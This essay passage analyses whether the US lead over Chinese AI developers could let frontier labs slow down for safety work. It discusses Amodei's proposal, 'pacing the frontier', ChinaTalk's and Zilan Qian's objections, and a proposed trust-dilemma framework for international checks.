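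The releases of spring 2026 suggest that keeping a model private can delay a follower that depends on its outputs, but does little against a rival that was about to build the same thing. Chinese developers were projected to need most of a year to match Mythos Preview, but OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which nearly matched it on PortBench, in the same month Mythos Preview was announced. OpenAI can't have learned much from the outputs of a model that had only just appeared, so it must have relied mostly on its own work.

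### The dispute over slowing down

A leader could use some of any time its lead provides to work on safety rather than to get further ahead. Amodei proposed this in his September essay, which called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. He expected progress to seem fast even then. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) describes his three steps as independent evaluators working inside the companies, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and eventually worldwide coordination.

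The idea is now called *pacing the frontier*. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines it as moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction create AI above a specified level of capability. The week before, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to make this possible.

Amodei argued that democracies acting alone can slow AI development only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries, mainly China. If they slow down by more, Chinese projects that don't slow down will overtake them. He therefore wanted to make the lead as large as possible, to leave more time for caution.

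If the follower's speed doesn't change, a leader that is seven months ahead can stop for seven months before the follower draws level. If it continues at half speed, it loses half a month of its lead every month, so the lead lasts 14 months. President Trump rejected giving up any of the lead. Kumari cites a Reuters report in which he stressed the importance of staying ahead of China, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

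ChinaTalk disputes the assumption that the follower's speed doesn't change. If close following gains Chinese companies about six months, and American companies hold each new model back for an extra six months, the Chinese companies have six months' less material to learn from. The true gap might stay the same or even grow. A limit on compute would shrink the US lead, but by less than one might expect, because each further step in capability takes several times more compute than the last. By the rough formula for compute and lag, a leader that gives up half its compute loses just under three months of its lead.

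That figure leaves out the experiments a company with half the chips would have to give up. ChinaTalk's estimate of 13 to 14 months is also uncertain, because nobody has seen Chinese companies work without American models to learn from. Still, Amodei's limit is probably too strict if it treats China's pace as fixed, because a follower that relies on the leader's work slows down somewhat when the leader does.

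Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organization GovAI, raised a different objection in ChinaTalk, that nobody has said how large a lead would be enough. When she visited Washington, several people told her that stricter export controls and measures against distillation would put the United States further ahead, so it could feel comfortable slowing down. She asked them how far ahead was far enough, and none of them seemed to have a clear answer. She concluded that the policies imply a larger lead is always better.

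Qian thinks the problem is mainly psychological. Evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models behind American ones, yet many Americans still fear that China has some hidden advantage that will soon show. She finds that the supposed advantages wouldn't matter much during a slowdown. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it lacks the advanced chips to turn that power into compute. A few famous researchers have returned to China, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Only about 1.1 percent of web content is in Chinese, so companies in both countries train their models largely on the same Western text.

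If people judge the lead by their fears, no measured gap will reassure them, and "get ahead first" becomes a permanent argument against regulation. Qian's criticism shows that Amodei's policy needs a stopping point, though it doesn't refute his claim that the lead limits how far democracies can slow down alone. A reasonable stopping point would be based on the work that the extra time is supposed to allow, such as the months evaluators need to test a new model and its safeguards.

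A lead large enough to make its owner feel safe could also look dangerous to everyone else. Katzke and Futerman point out that if superhuman AI would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, a nuclear-armed rival would have good reason to attack the project before it was finished, perhaps by sabotaging data centers. They call this a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back if it believed the others would too, and they propose international checks that could give states that confidence. These checks would let the front-runner slow down without first building a larger lead.
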